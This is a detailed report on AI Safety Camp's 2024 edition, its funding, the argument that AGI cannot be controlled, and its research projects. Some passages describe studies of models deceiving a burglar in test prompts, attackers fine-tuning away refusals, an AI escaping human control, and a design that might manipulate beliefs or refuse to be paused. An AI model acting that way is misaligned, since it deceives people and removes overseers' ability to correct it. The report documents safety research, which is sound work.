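# AI Safety Camp 2024 (the ninth edition) and its projects to pause or stop AI

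## How the 2024 camp was organised

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a programme in which small teams, made up largely of newcomers to the field, spend a few months trying out work meant to reduce the risks of AI. Its ninth edition, AISC9, ran online from January to April 2024. Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen were its only organisers, and they divided its projects into two areas. Most projects were in a broad area that included technical research on making advanced AI safe. The other, smaller area was for projects to restrict AI development, and the organisers described the camp as the first programme to host a special area for work on pausing AI. AISC was known for training safety researchers, but it was now also recruiting people who thought that companies should not build certain systems at all.

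### Eight earlier editions

In November 2017, Linsefors went to Effective Altruism Global in London, a conference on how to do the most good with limited resources, to look for people to do research with. Conversations in the corridors gave her a vague plan for a research retreat, which grew into the programme. Ellen and three others soon joined her as organisers. According to AI Safety Camp's 2018 account, five teams met for ten days in Gran Canaria in April 2018, after about six weeks of online preparation.

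The organisers of that first camp interviewed applicants and admitted them on condition that they find a team. Participants proposed topics and formed teams around the popular ones, so people were admitted without knowing what they would work on. The organisers listed this as one of the two main things to fix. The other was getting outside advice. Many senior researchers were slow to reply when asked to advise teams, and the organisers could not tell which specialists to approach until the teams had settled on topics.

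In its own statistics, AI Safety Camp lists later in-person camps near Prague and in Madrid, a move online in 2020 when plans for Toronto fell through, and an invitation-only return to Prague in October 2022. Mentors picked the topics for the online edition of early 2022. By the organisers' count, the first eight editions had 74 teams and 251 participants. Ellen advised on the second edition and helped organise the other seven. Linsefors organised the first and came back for the eighth.

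That eighth edition, in 2023, introduced the format that AISC9 inherited. A research lead proposes a project, picks the team, directs the work and takes part in it. In the 2023 call, AI Safety Camp told applicants that organisers would filter the applications before research leads interviewed anyone. Linsefors and Ellen dropped this step for AISC9. Leads read the applications themselves, and the organisers offered help only when a project received an overwhelming number.

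Their reason was partly that sorting team applications had taken more of the organisers' time than any other part of the camp. Reviewers also often could not judge whether an applicant suited a project that needed particular skills, while a lead usually could. The format also eased the old shortage of senior advisers, since a lead did not have to be one. In a discussion that AI Safety Camp hosted under a fundraising post in January 2024, Linsefors said that a lead has to write a workable plan and carry it out with the team, which she considered much easier than giving general mentorship. She conceded that inexperienced leads with inexperienced teams were a real problem, and her answer was to require every lead to write a plan and do a share of the work.

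### From proposal to presentation

AI Safety Camp opened the call for research leads on 13 September 2023. Applicants needed some research experience. A year of a PhD, an earlier AI safety programme or a research internship at an AI safety organisation was enough, and the organisers were willing to count other experience. Their project ideas did not have to be original, as long as they understood them and credited the source. Nobody could lead more than two projects.

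Anyone who applied by 6 October was guaranteed a call with an organiser and comments on the draft. The organisers then judged the revised version, due on 3 November, and disregarded the first attempt. They applied four criteria:

- **Theory of impact.** If the project succeeds, how does that make the world safer from large-scale risks of AI?
- **Plan and fit.** Can a remote team do the work in three months? The organisers advised applicants with very ambitious projects to carve out a smaller goal.
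- **Downside risk.** What harm could the project do, and how will the lead limit it? The organisers had one hazard chiefly in mind, that safety research can speed up AI capabilities, and they promised to reject any project they expected to advance capabilities more than safety.
- **The lead.** Does this person have the skills, the commitment and the time to see the project through, so as not to let a team down?

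These criteria were minimum standards, and none required a project to be among the most promising available. The organisers could not be much more selective, and later said that, as volunteers, they had settled for a selection that was good enough. They rejected about a third of the proposals for the area on restricting AI and a fifth of the rest.

In November AI Safety Camp published a list of 29 projects that people could apply to join. Applicants had until 1 December to apply with a favourite project in mind. Some projects needed mathematicians or programmers, while others needed people with skills in law, marketing, art or photography. Many roles required some knowledge of AI safety, mathematics or machine learning. Project leads interviewed applicants until 22 December, and every applicant was due an answer by 28 December.

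The camp opened on the weekend of 13–14 January 2024 with first team meetings and one-to-one conversations, and research began the next day. Each team met weekly and otherwise arranged its own hours. A team coordinator scheduled the meetings and checked on tasks, a light job that the research lead could also take on. Each person had to work at least five hours a week, half of what the 2023 edition had required. The lower minimum made the camp compatible with a degree or a full-time job, but it also limited what a team could be expected to finish, since five hours a week for fifteen weeks is about 75 hours per person, or roughly two ordinary working weeks.

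AI Safety Camp's timetable set aside 25–28 April for final presentations. Its event notice listed ten-minute talks on the weekend of 27–28 April, in five blocks with time for questions after each. Teams could continue afterwards, though the organisers advised against promising this at the start.

### Two areas, each with its own reviewer

The smaller area was officially called "To not build uncontrollable AI". Linsefors and Ellen defined it as work toward restricting how companies scale up AI, on the grounds that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people) cannot be controlled well enough in time. Ellen reviewed its proposals. The larger area, officially called "Everything else", was open to any other idea, including work on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend). Linsefors reviewed its proposals.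 This report calls them the restriction area and the general area.

Linsefors explained the division in the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, an appeal for donations by Remmelt and Linsefors (2024), where Remmelt is Ellen's first name. Ellen believed that no method could make AGI safe and wanted only projects that aim to stop AI progress. Linsefors thought alignment was probably possible and welcomed a wide range of attempts, including efforts to slow AI down. Because they disagreed, each could accept projects without the other's consent. Participants did not have to share Ellen's view to join the restriction area. Ellen wanted it open to anyone who thought that control of AGI was not on track, that it had fundamental limits, or that companies were doing growing harm with the AI they already had.

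The general area had 25 projects and the restriction area four.

| Area | Group of projects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | To not build uncontrollable AI | 4 |
| General | Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a neural network computes its outputs) | 6 |
| General | Evaluating and steering models | 6 |
| General | Agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) | 4 |
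| General | Miscellaneous alignment methods | 6 |
| General | Other | 3 |

Ellen's higher rejection rate explains little of this imbalance. If Ellen rejected a third of the proposals and accepted four, only about six had come in. Most people who wanted to lead a project in autumn 2023 proposed other kinds of projects.

Both areas mixed policy and technical work. Of the four restriction projects, one was technical and sought to define the conditions under which an AI product may operate, while others involved legal action and political messaging. In the general area, one team planned to study economic safety nets in case AGI disrupts jobs and incomes.

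Nor was work outside the laboratory new to the programme. The organisers of the Gran Canaria camp had listed "policy and strategy" among their four topics in 2018. The 2023 edition went a good deal further, and it had a heading for public policy and communication in its list of projects. AI Safety Camp (2023) summarised what came of three projects that would have looked at home in the restriction area or close to it:

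- Koen Holtman's team drafted text for the technical standards that were to accompany the European Union's AI Act. Holtman and some of the team's outside collaborators sat on the European committee writing those standards, so the drafts had a direct route into the process.
- Karl von Wendt's team mapped ways in which an AI could escape human control and turned two of them into stories. One concerned open-source developers whose self-improving program gets away from them; in the other, a company launches a charming assistant over the objections of its own safety staff.
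- Ellen led a team on the claim that AGI cannot be controlled. Ellen summarised the argument for researchers, a second member wrote versions for lay readers, and a third looked for connections with Islamic thought.

An older project on the same claim, "AGI Inherent Non-Safety", dated from the 2022 Prague camp, according to a list of funded projects that AI Safety Camp compiled for a later fundraiser.

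Earlier camps had included a few projects on regulation and uncontrollable AI, but AISC9 created a separate area for projects to restrict AI development, with a stated purpose and a reviewer who could admit projects on that basis alone. The organisers at one time called this area the "AI non-safety" stream. By the final presentations, its block of talks was called "Stop/Pause AI", a name that later editions kept. In the next call for research leads, AI Safety Camp said the programme's purpose was to ensure that future AIs are "either reasonably safe or not built at all". The four criteria for proposals stayed the same.

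### Unpaid organisers and frozen money

Linsefors and Ellen ran all this without pay. The camp's funding trouble went back to the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022. FTX's founders had financed the Future Fund, a grant-making body on which the camp had relied heavily. EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists three funders up to July 2022: the Future Fund had given $290,000, Effective Altruism Funds $180,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $130,000. Nearly half of the total had come from the Future Fund, and FTX's creditors might demand that money back.

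The organisers set aside $255K against such claims. Participants of the October 2022 camp in Prague never received their promised stipends, and in June 2023 the organisers froze a year's salary for three staff. Their operations coordinator had to leave. Linsefors and Ellen decided to run one more edition as volunteers.

The organisers still had $99K, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund had earmarked for stipends and which they could not spend on their own wages. In September 2023 they estimated that this would cover $1,000 for each team member and $1,500 for each research lead who asked for it, assuming about 60 participants. They could not reimburse software subscriptions or computing costs, which constrained teams that wanted to experiment on large models. They paid out $93,600 in stipends and recorded $160 in other running costs, for an online meeting tool. The total was low because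 it included no salaries for the organisers. Paying two organisers for four months would have added $56K, according to their own budget.

At the end of the camp, on 29 April 2024, Linsefors announced that donations were just enough to pay the two of them for a tenth edition. She also said that the shortage of staff most affected individual feedback on every proposal, which she called the biggest bottleneck in the system. Under the research lead format, the organisers no longer selected team members, but they still reviewed the projects.

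Robert Kralisch did not help organise AISC9, though later accounts of the programme often name him beside Linsefors and Ellen. He led a research project in the 2023 edition. His name first appears among the organisers in the call for the tenth edition, *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp (Virtual Edition, 2025)* (Linsefors, Ellen and Kralisch, 23 August 2024).

### How many people took part

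The organisers published several figures for the size of AISC9, at different times and on different bases.

| Date | Source | Count |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Camp, call for team members | 29 projects open to applicants |
| 24 January 2024 | Remmelt and Linsefors | 130 participants in 26 projects |
| 29 April 2024 | Linsefors | 159 participants |
| After the camp | AI Safety Camp, statistics by edition | 122 team members joined, 108 at the end; 29 teams |

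The number of projects changed partly because five were cancelled and two split, according to the organisers, but they did not explain how the total returned to 29 teams. The headcounts are harder to reconcile. The 122 are team members, whom the organisers had counted separately from research leads in 2023. Adding the 24 leads admitted for AISC9 gives 146, which matches neither the January figure nor the April one. Only four people who applied after the deadline joined a project, so late arrivals explain very little of the difference.

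Forty people applied to lead a project at the 2024 camp. Another 240 applied by the deadline to join one, and project leads accepted 156 of them, nearly twice as many as the year before.

AISC9 was the largest edition up to then by any of these counts. Linsefors called its staff of two the camp's smallest ever. The organisers' statistics also show two organisers for the October 2022 camp, but that camp had eleven participants.

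## The case for work to stop AI, and the four projects chosen for it

Ellen helped run a programme that trained people to make AI safe, but came to believe that advanced AI cannot be made safe. Ellen credits the technical reasoning to Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and Ellen's mentor. In June 2023, Ellen explained it to a wider audience in *The Control Problem*. If the reasoning is right, research on controlling AGI cannot succeed, and the only useful work is to prevent AGI from being built.

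### The uncontrollability argument

Ellen uses "AGI" more narrowly than most people, to mean machinery that keeps learning and also runs, repairs and replaces its own parts without human help. A fully automated economy would qualify, but GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did not. For such machinery to "stay safe", someone must be able to put an acceptable upper limit on the chance that it ever causes human extinction. In practice, Ellen is considering a period of decades to centuries.

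In this account, control is a feedback loop. A controller detects what is happening, models it, simulates what will follow, compares the result with a standard of safety, and makes corrections. Ellen thinks alignment needs the same loop, since even a system with good goals has to check whether its effects match them.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Parts wear out, so self-sufficient machinery has to make new ones. That takes mines, chemical plants and chip factories, and a huge, changing population of components that affect each other and their surroundings.
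2. Some of these effects happen to help the components that cause them to last longer or to multiply, and those components become more common. This is natural selection. It works even if no part of the system wants or plans anything.
3. Selection can act on any effect, including effects that nobody has noticed. A controller can act only on those it detects, understands and is able to correct. Each stage of the loop misses something, and the errors compound. A controller that removes every harmful variant it can detect also leaves the undetectable ones free to spread.
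4. Greater intelligence does not close this gap. A more capable system needs more components, and the possible interactions grow faster than the components do. Ten components form 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500.
5. Machines and people need different surroundings. Making silicon chips takes temperatures above 1,400 °C, and chips compute best when they are very cold, but human bodies need something near room temperature. Selection would gradually shift conditions on Earth toward what the machinery needs, until people could no longer live there.

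Landry estimated that this process would take less than 500 years. Ellen concludes that nobody could ever guarantee an acceptable limit on the risk, and also makes the stronger claim that extinction would become certain in the long run. Ellen considers the weaker claim sufficient reason never to build AGI, because humanity could not recover from being wrong.

In a later essay, *Designing for Perpetual Control*, Ellen compares safe AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Ellen argues that a system that keeps modifying itself has to remain safe after every modification, and that over a long enough period even a rare failure becomes likely. For this argument to work, Ellen needs to show that the risk cannot keep shrinking. If the chance of a fatal change is 1% in every decade, the chance of getting through 500 years is only about 60%. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves each decade, the total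 stays below 2% however long the system runs.

Ellen also asked, more modestly, whether a few million dollars should go to investigating the possibility that the problem has no solution. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had spent tens of millions on technical research that assumes a solution exists. Ellen concedes that the problem could turn out to be solvable, as flight did. The request makes sense even to someone who thinks the main argument is probably wrong.

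### Objections, and the search for a proof

Lucius Bushnaq, an AI safety researcher who took part in the camp's sixth edition, debated the argument with Ellen and Landry. As Ellen remembers it, Bushnaq thought a sufficiently powerful AI could control for any downstream effect that selection might act on. Ellen answered that more intelligence requires more components, which create more interactions to control. Bushnaq remained unconvinced and eventually dropped the discussion.

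Ellen's answer seems incomplete. A controller does not have to follow every interaction as long as it prevents the dangerous ones, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking air molecules. Ellen accepts in *The Control Problem* that all control is incomplete, and that what matters is whether more control is possible than is needed. Counting interactions cannot settle this, because theoverall count doesn't show how many are dangerous or whether one simple measure could block many at once.

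A commenter on *The Control Problem* objected that Ellen had at best shown control to be impractical, which is much weaker than showing it to be logically impossible. The commenter asked why people who can teach infants to use a toilet could not teach machines to leave Earth alone. Ellen replied that infants depend on adults and have evolved to listen to them, while self-sufficient machinery would not need people. Ellen also argued that even if some machines left, those that stayed would be enough to end human civilisation. The commenter pointed out that alignment research tries to build in by design what evolution has not supplied. Ellen agreed that this was the aim, but said practical impossibility would also justify doing everything possible to restrict AI development. Ellen's policy therefore does not require a strict proof, although the claim to have one has drawn much of the criticism.

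Landry had formalised the reasoning in a mixture of computer programs and specialised language that other researchers could not easily check. Over five conversations, he and the researcher Anders Sandberg worked out a simpler version, the "hashiness model". It is named after hash functions, in which a tiny change to the input produces a completely different output. Sandberg described a toy model in which simple mathematical functions stand in for the AGI and the system meant to keep it aligned. Researchers can vary how complex the functions are and how much they mix information to see when the alignment system can still ensure the desired output.

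*Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (Remmelt, 2024) proposed a project for the camp's tenth edition to turn this into a theorem. Ellen acknowledged that no such theorem yet existed in mathematical notation and promised at least one draft paper by April 2025. The team's summary in *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025) is much more cautious. In it, the team calls the work "a first, exploratory step" and asks whether the resources needed for control grow linearly, exponentially or in abrupt jumps. Ellen's fourth step depends on the answer, because if those resources grew only in proportion to the size of the system, a larger system might be able to supply them.

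### What participants had to believe

People could join the restriction area on any of three grounds, one of which was a belief in fundamental limits to control. In the discussion under Remmelt and Linsefors's appeal, Ellen reported coming to hold all three after three years of thought.

The three grounds support different policies. Someone who thinks research on safe control is behind schedule can favour a pause until it catches up. Someone worried about the harm companies already do can favour legal limits on the harmful products. Only a belief in fundamental limits to control implies that nobody should ever build AGI. None of the four projects Ellen accepted for 2024 relied on that belief. This fitted Ellen's wider strategy of allying with people who had their own reasons to restrain AI companies, such as artists, privacy campaigners, workers and opponents of data centres.

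### Operating limits, a news site and legal action

Igor Krawczuk's project was the technical one. According to *AISC 2024* (Pochinkov, 2023), a set of summaries of the year's proposals, Krawczuk objected to developers making language models safer by "blacklisting" bad behaviour. He wanted them to whitelist permitted uses instead. For example, a developer who uses a blacklist for a pharmacy's chatbot tries to list everything it must refuse, and a customer may find something the developer missed. With a whitelist, the chatbot may give opening hours and check whether a prescription is ready, and it passes every other question to a pharmacist.

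Engineers call such a specification an operational design domain. The term is familiar from self-driving cars, where it covers conditions such as road type, weather and speed. Khlaaf (2023) had already devoted a section of *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* to applying it to AI. Krawczuk sought four to six people to draft a specification and publish it for comment, collect use cases, study identity checks for users, and build a prototype. A rule of this kind would restrict general-purpose models most, because their developers sell them for uses that nobody has listed in advance. No published specification or prototype from the team is easy to find.

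Brian Penny's project, Luddite Pro, was a news website about AI and its effects on society. It was to cover subjects such as Adobe's payments to artists whose work trained its image generator, and the spread of apps that produce fake nude pictures. Penny also planned tutorials on Glaze and Nightshade, tools that artists use to protect their images from AI training, and ready-made letters to Congress and the US Copyright Office. The site already had plenty of articles but lacked readers, so Penny looked for people with skills in marketing, design and journalism. Figures on whether the team found an audience are hard to find.

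Ellen led the third project, "Lawyers (and coders) for restricting AI data laundering". Data laundering was Ellen's term for AI companies turning other people's work into training data. Ellen reasoned that if courts ordered companies to stop using copyrighted material, the companies would have to pause the training and release of large models. The lawyers on the team would file takedown requests under US copyright law and do preliminary research for a lawsuit in the European Union. Programmers would build a tool to let artists and writers check whether a dataset contained their work. The project was tied to the Creative Rights Coalition, a group of artists, writers, programmers and machine learning researchers.

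AI Safety Camp later gave new applicants this proposal as an example of how to write one. After the 2024 round, Ellen cited a policy paper from it, probably by this team, as an example of work that offers legal means to restrict AI companies, but did not mention any takedown or lawsuit. One weakness of the plan is that a company that loses a copyright case may be able to pay for a licence and continue training, so the lawsuit could make AI development more expensive without stopping it.

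### Messages to Congress

The fourth project has the fullest public record. Tristan Williams wanted to know whether people can influence policy by writing to, calling or visiting their members of Congress. In the proposal, *Assessing the Potential of Congressional Messaging Campaigns for AIS* (AIS stands for AI safety), Williams cited polls in which the share of Americans concerned about AI rose from 39% in 2018 to 68% in 2023. Most members of Congress seemed to have other priorities. Williams planned the project so that it could stop at any of three points: after five weeks, with a report on whether such campaigns work; after eight, with a plan for a campaign about AI; or after thirteen, with a working campaign, probably a website. One risk Williams listed was that lawmakers who were warned too early would no longer be listening when it mattered.

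The team did about 50 hours of research, held ten conversations with current and former congressional staff, and consulted organisations working on AI policy. Their best evidence came from two experiments in state legislatures, in which researchers randomly chose which legislators would receive emails from constituents. In Michigan, the emails raised the probability that a legislator would support the bill by 12%. In New Hampshire, they raised support for the key requests by 20%.

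The team had to rely on weaker evidence for Congress. In a survey of congressional staff, 70% of offices indicated that fewer than 50 personal messages could be enough to move an undecided member. The team wrote in their summary that the messages were enough to make the member take the requested action, but in the body of the report they wrote that the messages were enough to make the office *consider* it, which is a much weaker claim. Both claims depend on staff members' own judgement of what influences their office.

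The team also suggested that messages might work because legislators often do not know what their constituents think. A 1963 study compared opinions in each district with what its representative believed them to be, and found a correlation of only 0.19 on foreign affairs and 0.17 on social welfare, against 0.63 on civil rights, then a highly charged issue. A new subject such as AI may well be closer to the first two. As an example of success, the team described a 1985 campaign. After the House of Representatives dropped a strong bill on cleaning up toxic waste in favour of a weak one, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, mobilised its members in more than 200 districts. Five months later a stronger version passed by 391 votes to 33. This is a single example that the team chose, so it does not show how often such campaigns fail.

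Some evidence pointed the other way. A 2015 dissertation tested several factors that might make messages more effective and found mostly null results, and some offices had no effective way to take messages into account. The team acknowledged that good studies of Congress were lacking, but still concluded that contacting a legislator works "when done in the right way" and that a quick email asking for support for a specific bill is a reasonable use of time. That modest conclusion seems fair, though the state experiments are harder to apply to Congress, since the team itself advised writing to legislators with smaller constituencies.

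The team's firmest practical advice was to write personally. Template letters make up as much as 90% of what legislators receive, and the team thought they might even do harm. Luddite Pro, in the same area of the camp, was planning to hand out such letters. Personal messages are harder to get, because a campaign about AI would have to persuade people to put effort into something most of them don't do in a given year. Neblo (2025), in testimony to the House, reported that 22% of American adults said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year, and estimated the true share at about one in seven.

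Williams's team thus reached the first of the three stopping points. When they published the report, they still hoped to build the website and write a second report specifically about AI.

### Stop/Pause AI

By the tenth edition, which ran from January to April 2025, the projects in the Stop/Pause AI area had moved closer to organised protest. *AI Safety Camp 10* (2024), the call for team members, lists five proposals in this area, two of which still needed a leader. Two of the five were meant to help PauseAI, a grassroots group that seeks a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI systems. One would develop a strategy for recruiting active members, and the other would study lobbying outside the United States and conversations with the public.

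*AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* lists four projects in the area, the same number as in 2024:

- Chris Gerrby's team explored ways to expand PauseAI.
- Marcel Mir's team worked on a course about legal gaps that AI systems can exploit, and about who should be liable for the damage.
- Joep Meindertsma's team studied the supply chain for AI training to find points at which governments could intervene.
- Finn van der Velde and Sam Kirchner made short videos for the Stop AI campaign and handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months. They reported talking to thousands of people.

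The proposal for the Stop AI campaign set a target of showing its videos to a million people a week, but the summary gives no viewing figures. Williams's team had approached lobbying Congress as a research question, and it has since become routine for campaigners. PauseAI's *US Lobby Guide* explains to volunteers what to ask in a meeting with a congressional office and which experts to cite.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Such a delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but Ellen's argument implies that no amount of time would be enough and that the halt would have to be permanent.

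## The case for trying many approaches, and what those teams produced

Unlike Ellen, Linsefors thought alignment was probably possible. In the discussion under the January 2024 fundraising appeal, Linsefors also wrote that there was a significant chance the solution was something nobody had thought of yet, and the camp's general area followed from that view.

### Why Linsefors accepted so much

Linsefors had moved between many ideas in AI safety, had started more research projects than ever got finished, and was still very uncertain which approach was right. If a solution depends on a new idea, experienced researchers may not recognise it in advance, because they judge proposals by what they already know. Linsefors therefore thought that people should follow their own ideas rather than have organisers pick directions for them.

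Linsefors applied the camp's selection criteria broadly. A project's account of how its success would reduce AI risk only had to hold under some reasonable and consistent set of assumptions, which Linsefors did not have to share. Linsefors filtered hard only for whether the lead had really thought about AI risk and why the plan could make a difference, and discussed this with every lead in the area. Applicants then decided for themselves whether a project deserved their time.

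Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each of 25 projects has an independent 1% chance of leading to something important. The chance that at least one does is about 22%. An organiser who ran only five projects would need each to have almost a 5% chance to do as well. Running many projects is therefore better unless experienced reviewers can pick out projects that promising. The calculation leaves out what the participants could have done with their time instead.

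The same uncertainty about control led Linsefors to support the restriction area's projects to slow or stop AI, provided their side effects were not too harmful. If alignment is possible, slowing AI development gives researchers time to work out how to achieve it, and if Ellen is right, stopping is what matters.

### The range of projects

In the interpretability group, Nicky Pochinkov, who compiled *AISC 2024*, wanted to predict where a language model's text is heading over a long stretch, not just its next word. Pochinkov's team wrote two papers, one on whether different parts of a model specialise in different tasks and one on how best to disable neurons in an experiment. Jamie Coombes's team built a software library so that researchers wouldn't each have to write the same tools.

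In the work on evaluating and steering models, Rudolf Laine's project built on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what language models know about themselves and their circumstances. For example, it tests whether they can guess which stage of a model's life cycle a piece of text comes from. Laine was concerned that a model might need such knowledge to deceive its developers successfully. Jacques Thibodeau's team studied whether AI systems drift from their original aims when they train themselves or their successors.

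The projects on agent foundations were the most abstract. Alex Altair asked whether a system that reliably achieves a goal in many different environments must contain something like a model of the world and a planner. The team's post, "Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem", was a step towards stating that question precisely enough to prove an answer. Johannes C. Mayer wanted to work out the algorithms of intelligence directly and write them as an explicit program, much as a programmer can write a sorting routine. That was a lot to ask of two or three part-time team members, and it shows that Linsefors did little to screen out projects for being too ambitious.

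Another group of projects proposed or reviewed other alignment methods. Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea's team surveyed research on whether AI could do alignment research. They published several reviews, including one on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Paul Bricman worked on debate, in which language models argue against each other before a judge. The group's projects on agents that aim for a target, on deception and on harmful retraining all led to papers with detailed results. The remaining projects in the general area dealt with governance and events.

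### Agents that aim for a target

Engineers often design an AI agent to maximise a score. If the score leaves out something people care about, the agent may do extreme things for a slightly higher score. Jobst Heitzig's SatisfIA project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research explored agents that aim to stay within set limits, which the team called aspirations. In the camp proposal, Heitzig imagined an AI butler asked to make 100–150 ml of tea at 70–80°C, in at most ten minutes and for at most $1, with at least a 95% chance of success. The butler has no reason to do more once the tea is within those limits.

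*Aspiration-based designs 1: Informal introduction*, a post by the team, gives two reasons for the project. It may be impossible to write down a function that an AGI could safely maximise, and AGI may be inevitable. Anyone in the restriction area would have rejected the second premise, but Linsefors's rule only required the plan to make sense if that premise was true.

The simplest aspiration is an average. Suppose that one action is worth 0 on average, another is worth 10, and the target is 6. The agent takes the action worth 10 with probability 0.6, because 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, if the available averages are L and H and the target T lies between them, the agent chooses the higher one with probability

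p = (T − L) / (H − L).

On its own, a design that only requires an agent to meet its target on average would be dangerous. *Aspiration-based designs 2: Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes an agent tasked with returning the Earth to its pre-industrial temperature. The agent could meet this target on average by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

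The team's algorithm avoids such extremes where it can. It first calculates the highest and lowest totals the agent could still reach after each possible action. It then gives each action its own target, as close as possible to the current one. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current target and one whose target is at or above it, and randomises between them so that the average matches the current target. Once the result is known, it sets a new target for the next step.

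In the team's example, an agent should bring home 2.5 apples on average. At the market it can buy 3 or 6. Walking there always works, so it yields between 3 and 6 apples. Public transport gets there in time only two times out of three, so it yields between 2 and 4 on average, and staying at home yields 0. The agent could stay at home with probability 1/6 and otherwise walk and buy 3 apples. It could also take public transport, because 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If it arrives, it sets its new target a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75, so the overall average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. The team proved that this method always achieves the target average, as long as the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct.

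This adds a choice of route to the weighted coin, because many combinations of actions give the same average and the agent can select among them for safety. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea and extends the method to several quantities at once, such as apples, oranges and money spent. The target becomes a region instead of a number. With d quantities, the algorithm looks for d + 1 simple plans whose average results surround a point in that region (for two quantities, they form a triangle). It can then reach any average between them by mixing actions. The main computation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the environment. The team could not prove how long the search for the d + 1 plans takes, but in trials on random environments the number of attempts grew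 roughly in proportion to d.

One of their safety criteria is "disordering potential", a measure of how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried, or if it broke down. Another compares the agent's behaviour with a default, such as the way people usually do the task. Dima and colleagues advised against letting the agent fully minimise even these measures, since that would bring back the problem of maximising. They suggested making the agent more likely to choose safer actions instead.

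About a dozen people from AI Safety Camp and SPAR, another programme for new researchers, were working on the project in spring 2024, and Dima and colleagues thanked both programmes in their paper. The team proved a narrow mathematical guarantee, which concerns averages and depends on an accurate model of the world. They gave no comparable proof for the safety criteria. They also assumed that programmers would write the agent's decision rule by hand, which excludes agents that consist of a single large neural network.

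The team started from the hypothesis that an AGI should not maximise any function of the state of the world, but later work in this line relaxed that premise. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that AI systems softly maximise human power, favouring actions that leave people better able to achieve a wide range of goals. The paper includes an experiment in a small grid world and lists several possible side effects, including manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused. It calls for independent testers to try to break the approach. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds a measure of human power by starting with one person's ability to reach one goal, then combining the results across goals, people and time.

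### Self-other overlap

Marc Carauleanu of AE Studio, a software company that does AI safety research, led a camp project on deception. To deceive someone, an AI has to represent that person as different from itself. Carauleanu wanted to shrink this difference inside the network without affecting the model's abilities. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) reported the results. The paper credits support from AE Studio and the Foresight Institute but does not mention the camp, so it should count as work by the project's lead rather than the camp team.

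The team used pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one scenario, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal the object and the model has to suggest a room to him. The team trained the model to reduce the mean squared difference between its internal activity on the two prompts at one layer.

In the main test, the model is placed in a house with Bob, a burglar. One room contains a cheap object and another contains an expensive one, and the model's goal is to steal the expensive one. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and the model counts as deceptive if it points to the cheap one.

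| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When told to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys (78 billion) | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

General ability fell only slightly. Mistral's score on a standard test of conversation hardly changed, and the two larger models lost 0.4 to 0.5 points out of ten. In a treasure hunt that the training prompts had not covered, both larger models stopped deceiving altogether, but Mistral still deceived almost every time. In a workshop version of the paper, Carauleanu (2024) gave different figures for Mistral, a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%, which suggests that the starting rate depends a good deal on the details of the test.

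A more awkward problem with the burglar test is that a model that had merely lost track of who was who would also pass, because the honest answer to Bob is the answer the model would give itself. Carauleanu and colleagues checked for this by asking where Bob thinks an object is when he and the model have seen it in different places. Mistral and Gemma still got every answer right, and CalmeRys got 95.2%, which makes simple confusion unlikely at this level of training. Critics worried that pushing the method further could make an AI confuse the user's wants with its own, so that when someone asked for a sandwich, the AI would make one for itself.

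All three models were also playing a role assigned by the prompt. Carauleanu and colleagues wrote that an important next step would be to test models that conceal their intentions over a long period. Those tests would be much closer to the deception that worries alignment researchers.

### Models that resist harmful fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with a copy of a model can undo this with a little more training (fine-tuning). Domenic Rosati's project looked for "asymmetric control", methods that let people adjust a model towards human values but not away from them. AI Safety Camp credits the team with two papers on the subject.

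*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) came out in February, in the camp's second month. It sets four conditions for a good defence:

- **Resistance.** An attacker needs more training than they can afford.
- **Stability.** The model remains as useful as before.
- **Generalisation.** The defence works against harmful examples that the defender did not use.
- **Trainability.** People can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes.

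In a small demonstration, the team's first method prevented harmful training and kept the model stable, but it failed on trainability.

Three months later, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, presented a stronger method. They argued that ordinary safety training leaves harmful knowledge in place and only teaches the model not to use it, which is why attackers recover it so easily. Their method tries to remove the knowledge by training the model to minimise

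(error on harmless text) + α × (distance from noise) − β × (error on harmful text),

where α and β set the weight of each part. The first term keeps the model useful, and the last makes it worse at producing harmful text. The middle term pushes the network's internal activity on harmful text towards random noise, so that an attacker has little left to build on.

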